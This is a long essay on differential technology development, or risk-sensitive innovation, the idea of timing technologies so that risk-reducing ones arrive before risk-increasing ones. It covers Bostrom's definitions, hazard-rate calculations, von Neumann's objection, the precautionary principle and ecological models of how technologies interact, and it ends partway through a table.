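# Managing risk across emerging technologies: advancing those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it

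## What it means to manage risk across several technologies

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technologies by changing their relative timing, so that technologies that lower a risk arrive before, or instead of, those that raise it. A government follows this strategy when it funds vaccine research and restricts work on making viruses more transmissible, even if its officials don't know the term. The people who developed the idea were thinking of catastrophes, particularly from synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI). The precedent they usually cite is the deliberate advancement of low-emission energy, such as solar power, to limit climate change.

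### One technology at a time

Governments and research institutions already have ways to consider a technology's effects before it spreads. In technology assessment, analysts study how a technology is likely to affect health, work or the environment, and report to those who must decide about it, often a parliament. In responsible innovation, the researchers themselves try to foresee the social effects of their work and steer it while they still can. Safe-by-design is closely related. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* describes it as an effort to keep safety an active concern throughout a technology's life cycle, including the materials and products that come out of it.

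These approaches look far ahead, but they usually consider one technology at a time. Responsible innovation has "largely focused on shaping individual technologies", as Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) put it in the first version of their preprint *Differential technology development*. For example, an assessor of a machine that makes DNA to order would ask who might misuse it and how the manufacturer could screen its customers. The machine's danger also depends partly on whether a fast vaccine will exist by the time every laboratory owns such a machine, but that question would fall to another assessment, probably in another department. In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter on the same idea, Sandberg proposes treating the whole portfolio of technologies as "a system with internal interactions" that people can exploit to reduce risk.

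The novelty of this idea is debatable. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) acknowledges that it overlaps considerably with older fields such as safety engineering and sustainability, and does not try to define the boundary between them. The practice may also be very old. Sandberg suggests that the earliest case was Mohism, the school of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. The Mohists tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

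### Bostrom's definitions and the names that followed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats to the survival or long-term potential of humanity. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, and any ban will be imperfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended that people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and bring helpful ones into use sooner, above all any that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this meant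 promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen presents this passage alongside the restatement in Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the conjecture that some possible technology would devastate civilisation by default. The later version refers to developing technologies, whereas the earlier one referred to implementing them. Among helpful inventions, it also prioritises those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". That wording includes systems for deflecting asteroids, even though the threat is natural.

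In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published between the two papers, Bostrom applied the idea to AI and asked how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies would change the risks. The 2002 paper had already named and defined the concept, although Sandberg credits the book with stating it first. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders how much the list of approved technologies just follows what people are worried about at the time.

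Other writers extended the idea beyond technology. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing about the risks of rapidly improving AI, pointed out that a good outcome would also depend on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which are branches of philosophy. They recommended "differential intellectual progress," which means putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it, and which includes Bostrom's version as a special case.

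Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, went further and included wisdom and institutions. He asks the reader to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and political structures would have improved quickly along the way, but less than they actually did over several more centuries. He concludes, as a rule of thumb, that advancing technology in general may do net harm, with plenty of exceptions, while advancing social science probably does good. This claim is much bolder than Bostrom's, which compared technologies with one another rather than technology with everything else. Tomasik himself raises the main objection, which is that conditions now may be unusually good and a delay could last into another cold war.

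In a post on terminology, Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, treats differential technological development as a subset of differential intellectual progress, which is a subset of "differential progress". This last category is wide enough to include the spread of democracy or pacifism, if those turn out to reduce risk. The group also warns that reducing risk is not the same as doing good. Bednets that save infants from malaria may be an excellent purchase without changing any catastrophic risk, and if a very slightly risky technology is slowed, the welfare lost by people alive today could outweigh the reduction in risk.

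### From principle to lens

The idea circulated for two decades mostly among people who worry about existential risk. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, most of them at the University of Oxford, wrote their preprint to bring it to a wider research and policy audience. They announced it as, to their knowledge, the first academic article that tried to set out the principle comprehensively. They considered the names "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress", but chose the established name, shortened to "differential technology development", because it fitted best into the literature on responsible innovation. They limited the preprint to technology, although they saw merit in a broader definition that included methods and the design of institutions.

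Their claims became more modest over time. The first version proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, which called for influencing the relative timing of technologies to make use of their risk-reducing interactions. By the end of 2023, the revised preprint called the approach a "consideration". It was now one way to generate options, which policymakers should then examine more broadly, and not a substitute for the wider governance of innovation. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) then renamed the approach in the title of their peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, published in *Science and Public Policy*. Dropping the word "principle" looks right, because a government cannot use a rule that considers only risk to decide how much cheap energy or medical progress to give up for safety.

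Risk-sensitive innovation and differential technology development are thus two names for one approach. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc, for defensive acceleration. *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that d/acc puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing offence.

### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies by how they affect a given risk. Cars are a convenient example because everyone knows that they are useful and that they injure and kill people.

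A *risk-increasing technology* causes harm in use or makes a catastrophe more likely. The car is an example because of the road deaths it has caused. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that road deaths in the United States peaked in the 1970s at an average of more than 50,000 a year. It credits the later decline to both better technology and political pressure from safety campaigners.

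A *safety technology* lowers the risk by modifying the risky technology itself. Seat belts and airbags do this for cars. Sandberg's example is carbon capture, which reduces emissions from power stations that still burn fossil fuel.

A *defensive technology* lowers the risk from another technology without changing that technology. A helmet helps protect a cyclist who is hit by a car, but it doesn't change the car. Vaccines and protective masks help protect people from an engineered virus in the same way.

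A *substitute technology* gives similar benefits with less risk, as a train does for a commuter who would otherwise drive. The term "risk-reducing technology" covers safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

A technology's category depends on which risk is being considered, so a label such as "substitute" is incomplete unless it specifies the risk. An electric car is a substitute for a petrol car if the concern is the climate, but if the concern is pedestrian safety, it is just another car. The New York cab that ran over a man named Bliss in September 1899 was electric. Mining the metals for electric car batteries also carries risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* examines solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving retrofits of buildings, and gives twelve cases for each in which reducing one risk creates or worsens another.

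Sometimes people agree on the risk but disagree about whether a technology reduces or increases it. Nielsen's clearest case is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s. Many analysts argued that the shield, though it sounds defensive, would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to strike first, and a rival who sees the shield going up may act rashly before it is finished. Both sides wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they disagreed about how governments would respond to the shield, which could not be settled by inspecting the hardware.

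### Dual use and the hazard rate

Much of the difficulty comes from technologies that are *dual-use*, meaning that people can use them for both good and harm. Sandberg's example is the aeroplane, which can fly passengers over a city or drop bombs on it. Conversely, American planners in Project Plowshare hoped to use nuclear explosives for very large civil engineering works. Whether a dual-use technology increases risk depends on who will hold it and what else will exist by then. Convergence Analysis similarly argues that later inventions can change how dangerous an existing technology is.

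The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a technology brings a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through any single year is then 99 percent, but the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 percent. A catastrophe at some point in the century is therefore more likely than not. A protective technology can lower the rate only once people use it, so its timing determines how many years the world spends at the higher rate.

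### Two abilities the approach requires

According to the 2024 article, this is useful in practice only if someone can anticipate or identify the impacts of technologies and influence the relative timing of technological advances.

The first demand is easier to meet than it looks, because the words "or identify" mean that nobody has to predict every harm in advance. Coal had been in use for generations before governments began to promote low-emission energy to address climate change, and according to the first version of the preprint, the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. But where a single accident could be irreversible, identifying the danger late is of little use, so the approach again depends on foresight.

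The second demand concerns relative timing, so a government that cannot slow a dangerous technology may still be able to speed up one that protects against it. If the protective technology depends on a hard scientific problem that extra money will not solve sooner, delaying the dangerous one is the only way left to narrow the gap. Sandbrink and colleagues think that government funders, regulators, philanthropic funders and companies could all use the approach. They find only that judging impacts and influencing timing are "sometimes viable". A funder who can influence timing but has misjudged the impacts may speed up the wrong technology.

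## The argument for assessing technologies together

The case for changing when technologies arrive, rather than simply banning the dangerous ones, has four premises:

1. If research continues, people will eventually build most of the useful capabilities that are possible.
2. Bans leak. They can slow a technology down, but they rarely keep it from everyone for good.
3. The order in which technologies arrive is often contingent, meaning that it could easily have been different.
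4. The harm that a technology does depends on which other technologies exist at the time.

If these hold, people can reduce a risk by changing when technologies arrive, even if they can't permanently prevent any of them. For example, a powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects banks and private messages. People may be unable to stop engineers from building one, but it will do far less damage if banks have already switched to encryption that resists it. Sandberg describes Google and the US National Security Agency as racing to get such encryption in place before a quantum computer is built.

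The premise about bans is fairly safe. Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrict products and technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons. Some worked quite well, but he concluded that none was completely effective. The premise that technologies affect one another's dangers is also hard to deny, since they can enable, improve, replace or obstruct one another. The premises about eventual completion and the order of arrival need more defence.

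### The technology completion conjecture

Bostrom calls the strongest form of the first premise the technology completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes it from *Superintelligence*.

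Sandberg supports this with inventions that took a long time to arrive. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters flew a few centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. In 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about using genetic engineering to improve human health, and doctors now practise gene therapy. This is weak evidence because an idea that nobody built is unlikely to appear on such a list.

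Taken strictly, the conjecture is false, as Sandberg points out. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilisation has finite matter and time, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this uninteresting and asks instead whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability if it, or even just a small group within it, wanted to. That version is more plausible but much harder to test, because a defender can always reply that a missing capability was unimportant or will be developed later.

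A more serious difficulty is path dependence, in which early choices, sometimes accidental, shape what people build later. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) noted that engineers had so far tied nuclear reactors to the traditional steam generator, much as the first car makers built cars to look like horse-drawn buggies. If such habits can last forever, people may never develop some possible capabilities.

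Sandberg accepts that path dependence matters for a while, but takes the conjecture to mean that it does not matter in the long run. Most discussion of path dependence has covered fairly short spans of history, so neither side has much evidence about the very long run. Part of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes capabilities from devices. Engineers have built computer switches from relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Historical accidents may have influenced which they used in a given decade, but computing did not depend on any single one.

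The argument for changing timing needs only the weaker claim that some dangerous technologies will probably arrive despite efforts to stop them, and that people can change when they arrive. Strong path dependence would help the argument, because a safe substitute that became established first might keep the risky technology out for good. The argument would fail if each technology arrived at a fixed time whatever anyone did.

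When a government proposes to cut research funding, according to Bostrom, scientists tend to reply that the cuts are futile because somebody, somewhere, will do the work anyway. This comes close to claiming that technologies arrive on a fixed timetable. Bostrom answers that funding still influences when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He also observes that almost nobody raises the futility objection against an *increase* in funding, although it applies equally well. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone, so if the harm is coming anyway, each country does better by taking the benefit. This makes it hard for rival countries to organise a delay, but it doesn't mean the arrival date is fixed.

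Some technologies can only come in one order, since a telescope requires clear glass and a telegraph requires electricity, and no policy could have changed that. Independent inventors also sometimes reach the same result at about the same time, which suggests that an invention's date is not very flexible once its preconditions exist. But Sandberg points out that other technologies, such as the semaphore for long-distance signalling, are "sleeping beauties", known to be possible long before anybody invests in them. Many technologies also develop slowly and independently of one another, so either of two could come first.

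Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World, but somebody would also have had to carry them across the Atlantic and give them to the people the newcomers were conquering. Still, the order of the inventions could easily have been different, which is all the premise requires.

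### What a period of vulnerability costs

Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a "period of vulnerability" between the development of dangerous self-copying nanomachines and the deployment of adequate defences. Any risky technology can have such a period, and a simple calculation shows why its length matters.

Suppose that a technology brings a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, until a defence cuts the rate to 0.1 percent. At a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of a catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. If the defence comes into use ten years after the technology, *ht* is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is about 9.5 percent. If the wait is only five years, the chance is about 4.9 percent. (Multiplying the yearly chances of survival together gives almost the same results.)

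People can shorten the wait for the defence from ten years to five by either developing the defence sooner or delaying the risky technology. The table counts years from when the risky technology would have arrived without intervention. The last row covers the case where nobody can develop the defence until the risky technology exists.

| Case | Risky technology arrives | Defence in use | Period of vulnerability | Risk in that period | Benefits postponed |
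|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 years | 9.5% | None |
| Defence five years earlier | Year 0 | Year 5 | 5 years | 4.9% | None |
| Technology five years later | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 4.9% | 5 years |
| Technology five years later, defence depends on it | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 years | 9.5% | 5 years |

Over a century, delaying the technology reduces risk very slightly more than advancing the defence. Without intervention, the risk over the hundred years is 17.3 percent. Advancing the defence lowers it to 13.5 percent, and delaying the technology lowers it to 13.1 percent, because delay gives the world five years with no hazard from the technology. But everyone also goes without the technology's benefits for those five years. If the technology is a cancer treatment whose methods also help people engineer viruses, patients go five years without the treatment.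 A government that can do either should normally advance the defence, unless that would cost more than the benefits it preserves are worth.

Delaying a risky technology does not shorten the period of vulnerability if developing a defence takes ten years of work with the technology itself. After a five-year delay, researchers would start and finish that work five years later. The delay would postpone both the danger and the benefits without making the wait for a defence any safer.

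Many real cases lie somewhere in between. Cryptographers can design encryption against quantum computers that nobody has built yet, whereas car makers improved safety partly by observing cars in use as they spread. Suppose researchers can do six of the ten years of work on a defence beforehand, but the other four only once the technology exists. Each of the first six years of delay then shortens the period of vulnerability by a year, provided researchers spend it on the defence. After six years of delay, the period is four years and the risk is 3.9 percent. Further delay does not reduce either.

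Some risk remains even after a defence is in place. If the defence cuts the annual risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a hundred years with it carry about the same total risk as ten years without it, roughly 9.5 percent. Improving a defence can therefore be worth as much as getting it sooner. These figures assume that the annual risk is known and constant. Nobody has such a figure for an engineered pandemic, and the risk would probably rise as more people gained access to the technology.

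### Two errors of one-at-a-time assessment

Someone who assesses a single technology may approve one that is harmless alone but enables a dangerous one. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist who makes scientific institutions more effective, for example by funding an organisation that repeats important experiments. Such a grant seems safe, but if science as a whole speeds up, the discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons may also come sooner. The defence against these weapons might come from AI, which develops mostly outside the academic institutions that such grants affect. In that case, the grant would not make the defence arrive any sooner.

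In the worked example, suppose faster science brings the risky technology forward by five years and leaves the date of the defence unchanged. The period of vulnerability grows from ten years to fifteen, and the total risk over that period rises from 9.5 to 13.9 percent. A single grant would not have an effect this large, but a national research budget might. An assessor who considered only the experiment-checking organisation would record no risk.

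Laboratory equipment can have the same effect. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to making bioweapons had been the difficulty of the biological research, rather than access to materials. If she is right, a tool that makes laboratory work easier for people with little training removes an unintended protection. An assessor would notice this only by considering the tool together with the pathogens it could help people make.

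The opposite error is to reject a technology that is risky alone but protects against others. Suppose that introducing a technology carries a one-off 2 percent chance of catastrophe but makes the defence in the worked example available five years earlier. The combined risk is then about 6.8 percent, compared with 9.5 percent without the technology. An assessment of the technology alone would count only the 2 percent, which makes it look like something to refuse.

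Bostrom used this reasoning in 2002 to argue for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. He thought that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. Sandberg restates the argument as a comparison between the risk of making a transition and the risk of staying vulnerable. He reports that AI safety researchers still widely debate it, and adds that superintelligence might fail to handle some risks and might introduce new ones.

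The reasoning is also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to build something dangerous can claim that it will protect people from something worse. An assessor should therefore ask how much sooner the technology would make that protection available, and whether a safer technology could do so just as soon.

Nobody could study every combination of technologies in depth, since twenty technologies form 190 pairs even before counting groups of three. Sandbrink and colleagues propose the narrower task of using interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks. An assessor who starts from engineered pandemics, for example, has to consider only the technologies that make such a pandemic more or less likely or deadly.

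### Why a financial portfolio is a poor model

Sandbrink and colleagues write of reducing such risks "across a technology portfolio". Wallace and Rafols note that funding agencies and large public research institutions increasingly speak of their "research portfolio", a notion companies have long used to manage research for profit. They find that the notion remains ill-defined where the aim is to benefit society.

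An investor judges a share partly by how much it adds to the risk of everything else she owns, and a technology assessor could usefully do the same. The rest of portfolio theory applies poorly to technologies. If an investor divides her money equally among 25 shares whose returns are independent and equally variable, her returns typically stray from their average by only a fifth as much as they would with a single share, because the risk is divided by the square root of the number of shares. Diversification reduces the effect of losses on some shares because they tend to coincide with gains on others.

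Catastrophes don't average out in this way. If each of ten technologies independently carries a 1 percent chance of destroying civilisation, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6 percent, and the benefits of the others can't make up for it. An investor who loses a tenth of her money can earn it back, but some technological losses are irreversible. Unlike diversifying shares, backing a wider variety of dangerous technologies therefore increases the overall risk.

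Technologies also affect one another causally. Portfolio theory accounts for shares that rise and fall together, but not for one holding changing the risk from another, as a vaccine does when it reduces the number of people a virus can kill. Timing matters too, because a vaccine that would protect millions if it were ready before the virus appeared may be nearly useless afterwards. And while an investor chooses a whole portfolio, a government chooses only some of the technologies that are developed, and companies and other governments keep adding more without its permission.

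### Von Neumann's objection

In his 1955 essay, von Neumann argued that people could not choose among technologies for long. He had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and served on the US Atomic Energy Commission, so he knew how hard it was to contain a technology. In passages that Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He described the parts of technology, and the sciences beneath them, as so intertwined that inhibiting the harmful parts would in the long run require ending all technological progress.

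Von Neumann thought that a separation of science into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade. His evidence was military secrecy. Governments had tried hard to separate classified science from open science, and in his view they had never succeeded for more than perhaps five years. He also believed that prohibition was contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age. In an extract reprinted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he wrote that the only safeguard was a series of small, correct decisions, made day by day or year by year.

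Clancy replies that even if all this is correct, a separation of several years could be quite valuable when transformative AI might be close. The worked example supports him, since a five-year separation cuts the risk from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, provided the defence advances during those years. Clancy also says he isn't imagining a programme to slow science, only one to direct effort towards goals other than speeding it up. Funding vaccine research prohibits nothing, so the appeal to the ethos of the industrial age is a weak objection to it.

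Von Neumann described a period of vulnerability in which, he feared, minor inventions in nuclear weapons could decide a conflict before anyone had time to devise countermeasures. If people can foresee a weapon, that is a reason to start work on countermeasures early.

His objection applies more strongly to the size of the lead people can hope for. Research on how a virus evades the immune system can help both a vaccine designer and a weapon maker, and if every advance in defence also advances the threat, the gap between them hardly moves. His estimate of half a decade was also for the military secrets of the 1950s. Computer code travels much faster than enriched uranium, and Sandberg reports that this portability largely defeated American attempts to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. People therefore have to judge case by case whether they can advance a defence without also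 advancing the threat.

### The precautionary principle

Governments already have a widely accepted principle for dealing with uncertain dangers, called the precautionary principle. They adopted its best-known version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. There are more than twenty versions, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, ranks three of them by strength.

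The Rio version is the weak one. A strong version came from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, where 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. They did not mention costs or require that the possible harm be serious. Under a super-strong version from 2002, if significant damage is possible but uncertain, nobody may go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, read literally, this requires complete certainty, which is more than an American court needs to convict someone of a crime.

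A government that followed the super-strong version of the precautionary principle would keep wrongly rejecting protective technologies, because a new defence usually has uncertain side effects. *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond* reports that critics similarly fault the principle in general for considering the risks of technological change but overlooking those of regulation.

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, replies that this describes a bad application of the principle. Properly used, the principle covers every option equally, including doing nothing. It need not lead to a ban, since regulators can also respond with stricter standards, containment, licensing or monitoring. He also denies that precaution stops innovation, arguing that holding back nuclear power helped renewable energy, and that holding back genetically modified crops helped marker-assisted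 breeding, in which breeders use DNA tests to select plants. His form of precautionary appraisal includes comparing a technology with possible substitutes.

On this reading, precaution and differential technology development overlap a good deal. They differ mainly in that precaution justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but doesn't establish which technology should come first. Differential technology development provides an order, but only if people know roughly which technology reduces which risk. Stirling emphasises cases of ignorance, in which nobody has thought of the harm, as with the damage to the ozone layer. Nobody could have sped up work on a defence against that in advance. Monitoring and a variety of alternatives would have been more useful, and precaution justifies both.

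Kaivanto turns the weak principle into a decision rule. A regulator can wrongly block a technology or wrongly allow it. If the loss from wrongly blocking it would be far smaller than the loss from wrongly allowing it, the regulator should block it, and if the loss would be far larger, the regulator should allow it. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor, for example through a trial of limited size and duration. Kaivanto argues that this rule also accommodates the weak form of the "innovation principle", which European industry groups have promoted since 2013 and under which regulators should take full account of effects on innovation.

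This rule can account for interactions between technologies if the regulator counts lost protection among the harms of blocking a technology, and any dangerous successor among the harms of allowing it. The answer then depends on when the regulator decides. For example, a cheap machine for making DNA might be worth blocking while vaccines take a year to develop, but worth allowing once they take a week.

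## How technologies enable, improve, replace and obstruct one another

People who want to reduce a risk by changing when technologies arrive need to know how one technology affects another. If a dangerous machine cannot work without a certain component, a government that controls the component also controls the machine. If the component only makes the machine cheaper, the same control will slow its spread but not prevent it. Some links between technologies are technical, while others depend on money, habits or the law.

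### Technical links

The strictest link between technologies is a prerequisite, something a technology cannot do without, such as clear glass for a telescope. Dutch spectacle makers were selling telescopes by about 1608, but the people who had learned to make clear glass had other purposes in mind. A ruler who held back clear glass to prevent telescopes would also have deprived people of spectacles and decent windows. Most prerequisites have many uses, so withholding one to stop a single technology means giving up many other benefits.

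Some prerequisites also have alternatives. A ban on vacuum tubes, for example, would not have prevented computers, because computers can be built with other kinds of switches. Before restricting a component, a regulator should find out what else could do the same job.

A technology may also become possible only once an existing one improves enough. Sandberg reports that in 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg, a Swedish scientist, observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Steam engines had the force but weighed too much, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a light petrol engine. Engines had improved gradually for decades with little effect on flight, until one was light enough. Someone trying to predict the aeroplane would have learned more from the progress of engines than from failed flying machines.

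Complements are technologies that work separately but are more useful together. Telephones worked over wires long before people combined them with radio to make mobile phones. Computers complement almost everything electrical because they can control it. Combining technologies can also create a danger that neither posed alone. Connecting a water company's pumps to a computer network lets the company run them more precisely, but also gives hackers a way to interfere with the water supply.

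Substitution seems the simplest link. Kerosene made from petroleum, for example, replaced whale oil in lamps. But a new technology can at first enlarge the old one's market. *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* (Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz, 2018) describes the trade in ice cut from ponds in winter and stored for the summer. Once steam-powered freezing machines made ice available all year, refrigeration spread so widely that demand for pond ice tripled. Both kinds of ice continued to sell into the twentieth century, until electric refrigerators left delivered ice with only a few specialised uses. A funder who supports a substitute for a dangerous technology should therefore check whether it might first increase demand for that technology.

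### Links through money, habits and the law

Two technologies with no technical connection can still compete for money and talent. Hillman (2008), in *Environmental Assessment and Strategic Technology Choice*, gives an example from Sweden, where a 1991 political agreement led to a national programme for testing biofuels in heavy vehicles. The programme began with ethanol, but a growing share of its money went to biogas. Such competition can reduce risk. If the same few virologists could either develop vaccines or make viruses more transmissible, hiring them to develop vaccines also slows the more dangerous work. Competition can also do harm if an exciting but risky field attracts people who would otherwise have worked on defences.

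Standards and network effects favour whichever technology becomes established first. A network effect occurs when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Few drivers will buy a car that runs on an unusual fuel if they can't refuel it, and few filling stations will sell the fuel if hardly anyone drives such a car. Petrol cars already have filling stations, and they have benefited from more than a century of improvements in engines and practices. *Alternative fuel vehicles turning the corner?* presents a model of the car market in which manufacturers learn from experience and some of that learning spreads to rival technologies. In this model, a superior but radically new kind of car can fail even if it goes on sale at the same time as an inferior hybrid. Although this result comes from a simulation, it shows that a safer technology may fail even if it is better than its rivals.

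Making a new technology compatible with what people already have can reduce its disadvantage against established ones. Swedish car makers developed "flexifuel" cars that could run on petrol as well as on blends containing methanol or ethanol. Drivers could then try the new fuel without depending on it.

An earlier technology can also change the laws and attitudes that affect a later one. Swedish advocates of methanol campaigned for more favourable taxes on alcohol fuels, and ethanol later benefited from the changes. Ethanol suppliers also adapted the names of methanol blends, so M85, which was 85 percent methanol, was followed by E85. Tests of electric cars in the 1990s also helped other fuels, because cities created organisations to run them that were large enough to try many kinds of vehicle, which they grouped together as "clean vehicles".

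Sometimes an established industry uses the law to obstruct a new competitor. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely because of the dairy lobby, and finally lifted the ban in 1949. While the ban was in force, butter makers did not have to improve their product to compete with margarine.

### Classifying interactions by who gains

Business researchers have usually described the relationship between technologies as competition. Utterback and Pistorius (1997), in *Multi-mode interaction among technologies*, borrowed a wider set of relationships from ecology. In pure competition, each technology slows the other's growth, and in symbiosis, each speeds it up. In a predator–prey relationship, the predator technology slows the growth of the prey technology, which speeds up the predator's growth.

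In *A framework for analysis of multi-mode interaction among technologies*, Sandén and Hillman (2011) extended the list to six by including cases where a technology is unaffected. They tested their classification on the history of alternative fuels in Sweden from 1974 to 2004. In the table, a plus sign means that the interaction helps a technology grow, a minus sign that it hinders growth, and a zero that it has no effect.

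| Interaction | Effect on A | Effect on B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | − | − | Ethanol (A) and biogas (B) seek support from cities that mostly choose one fuel |
| Symbiosis | + | + | Suppliers of wheat ethanol (A) and wood ethanol (B) lobby together |
| Neutralism | 0 | 0 | Two fuels have different raw materials and different customers |
| Parasitism | − | + | Biogas (B) takes money from a programme meant for ethanol (A) |
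| Commensalism | 0 | + | Ethanol (B) benefits from the tax campaign for methanol (A) |
| Amensalism | 0 | − | An established fuel (A) shuts out a newcomer (B) at no cost to itself |

Two technologies can have several of these relationships, at once or in succession. In Sweden, wheat farmers and forest regions both supported ethanol, because vehicles could use it whether it came from wheat or wood. The country had far more wood, so wood ethanol looked more promising in the long run, but wheat ethanol was available sooner. Its advocates could present it as a bridge to wood ethanol. This argument weakened as wood ethanol gained support and imports of sugar cane ethanol increased.

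These labels are a matter of interpretation, and another historian might label the same episode differently. Fitting equations to sales figures is a stricter test.

### Two growth equations

Suppose that *x* and *y* measure how widely people use two technologies, for example in millions of users. A pair of equations, which ecologists first developed for animal populations, describes how each changes over time:

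d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bx*² + *cxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *dy* − *ey*² + *fxy*

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate of change. In the first equation, the term *ax* makes use grow faster as more people adopt the technology, *bx*² slows growth as the market fills up, and *cxy* represents the other technology's influence. The second equation works the same way, and the *d* on its right-hand side is a constant that multiplies *y*.

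The signs of *c* and *f* show how the two technologies interact. They compete if both signs are negative and support each other if both are positive. If *c* is positive and *f* is negative, *x* gains at the expense of *y*. If *c* is zero, *y* does not affect *x*, and if *f* is zero, *x* does not affect *y*.

Let *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* all be 0.3. Without any interaction, *x* stops growing at 1, where 0.3*x* equals 0.3*x*², and *y* also stops at 1. When they interact, they settle where both rates of change are zero. With *c* and *f* both at −0.15, for example, *x* and *y* end up equal, so 0.3 − 0.3*x* − 0.15*x* = 0 and *x* is two thirds.

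| Relationship | *c* | *f* | *x* settles at | *y* settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Competition | −0.15 | −0.15 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Mutual support | +0.15 | +0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| One-sided gain | +0.15 | −0.15 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

In all these cases both technologies survive, and their starting levels don't affect where they settle, provided both have some users to begin with. But when competition is stronger, with *c* and *f* both at −0.45, each technology hinders the other more than it hinders itself. Whichever starts with more users settles at 1 and the other disappears, even though the two are otherwise identical, so a head start matters most in markets like this.

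Utterback and colleagues let the coefficients vary over time because technologies, unlike wolves and deer, can change roles. They fitted the equations to sales of plywood and oriented strand board, two building materials, between 1964 and 2014. Plywood requires large, straight trees, which had become scarce and expensive by 1980. Oriented strand board, made from strands of smaller trees, was cheaper and stronger. According to the fitted model, the two supported each other's growth until 1973, strand board then mostly gained at plywood's expense until 1999, and they competed after that.

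This is one case, and its early figures are doubtful because strand board was still under development around 1980. Those figures probably reflect mainly wafer board, a cruder panel that the database groups with strand board. Builders may also have bought more of both materials because they were building more houses, an effect the equations have no term for. The researchers noticed that the relationship seemed to change when construction slowed, but acknowledged that a match found afterwards does not rule out other explanations.

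### From adoption to danger

The equations describe how many people adopt a technology, not how dangerous it is. Suppose a safety device halves the harm each machine does, but also reassures enough buyers to double the number of machines in use. The device and the machine have helped each other spread, but the total harm is unchanged. If the device had cut the harm per machine by three quarters, total harm would have halved despite the extra machines.

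A separate table is therefore needed for risk. Most of these examples come from Sandberg.

| Technology | Effect | Risk affected | How it does this |
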